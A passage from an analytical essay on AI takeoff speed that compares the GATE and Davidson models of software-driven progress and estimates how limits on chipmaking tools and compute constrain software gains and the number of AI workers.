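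In *GATE*, therefore, better software leads to more research only by raising world output, which gives the planner more money to spend. With the default settings, software efficiency initially grows 70% a year on a research budget of $5 billion. For efficiency to grow tenfold a year, the planner would have to spend about $25 trillion a year. Once software was ten times as efficient, maintaining that growth rate would require spending over 40 times today's world output, even ignoring the cap on efficiency.

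Potlogea and Ho give the same explanation in a note to their essay. *GATE* can produce a gain of several orders of magnitude in a year, but only if the whole economy grows by roughly 1,000% a year or more. They conclude that the model can't produce a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it, with AI improving rapidly without much increase in economic growth.

In Davidson's 2023 model, effective compute is an input to software research, so a better algorithm gives developers more AI researchers even if the economy doesn't grow. But the model treats tasks as complements, so those that still need humans can slow this feedback loop until AI can do nearly everything.

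At 31% a year, his rate for software progress driven by human investment, software alone would take about 30 years to cross four orders of magnitude. To do it in three years on fixed hardware, software would have to improve about ten times as fast. In his best-guess scenario, AI automation more than halves the length of takeoff. Part of that speedup comes from better chips and a larger economy, so the result doesn't show how much software could do alone.

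### When tools still matter

If compute limits experiments, a shortage of EUV machines would slow software progress as well as hardware growth. Suppose research effort can grow only as fast as compute, and the returns to research are one. If the number of installed tools grows 25% a year, and chips and throughput improve as assumed in the earlier time-horizon calculation, compute grows about 1.7-fold a year. Software then also improves about 1.7-fold a year, well below the recent threefold pace.

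Tool supply also matters if software gains run out partway through takeoff. In *GATE*, software progress slows as it approaches a cap, which is a 10,000-fold gain by default, and its growth rate has already halved after a hundredfold gain. Progress could stall much earlier if AI can improve only some parts of the process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two algorithms that must both run, each using half of the compute. If AI improves one until it needs almost no compute, overall efficiency only about doubles.

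Suppose software covers the first two OOMs of Davidson's gap and then stops improving. If the largest training run's share of the world's compute is also at its limit, growth in the compute stock has to cover the other two. At the same rates of improvement in chips and throughput, that takes 11 years if the number of tools grows 10% a year, about 9 years at 25%, and under 5 years if it doubles annually. Tool growth therefore makes a much larger difference here than when software keeps improving throughout takeoff.

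The number of AI workers depends on chips even if the best system is already as capable as anyone needs. Developers can train a system once and copy it freely, but every copy needs computing power for as long as it works. In *GATE*, replacing one human worker on the hardest tasks takes about 10^24 FLOP a year. The estimates of chip sales and growth discussed earlier suggest that the world's AI chips can now perform around 10^30 FLOP a year. That would be enough to replace a million people doing the hardest tasks, or 100 million if software became a hundred times as efficient, out of a world labour force of 3.6 billion.

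Binder assumes, much more optimistically, that eight graphics processors can replace a hundred workers. That would allow about 400 million AI workers on today's chips without better software. A few million might be plenty for AI research but far too few to run the world's factories and offices.
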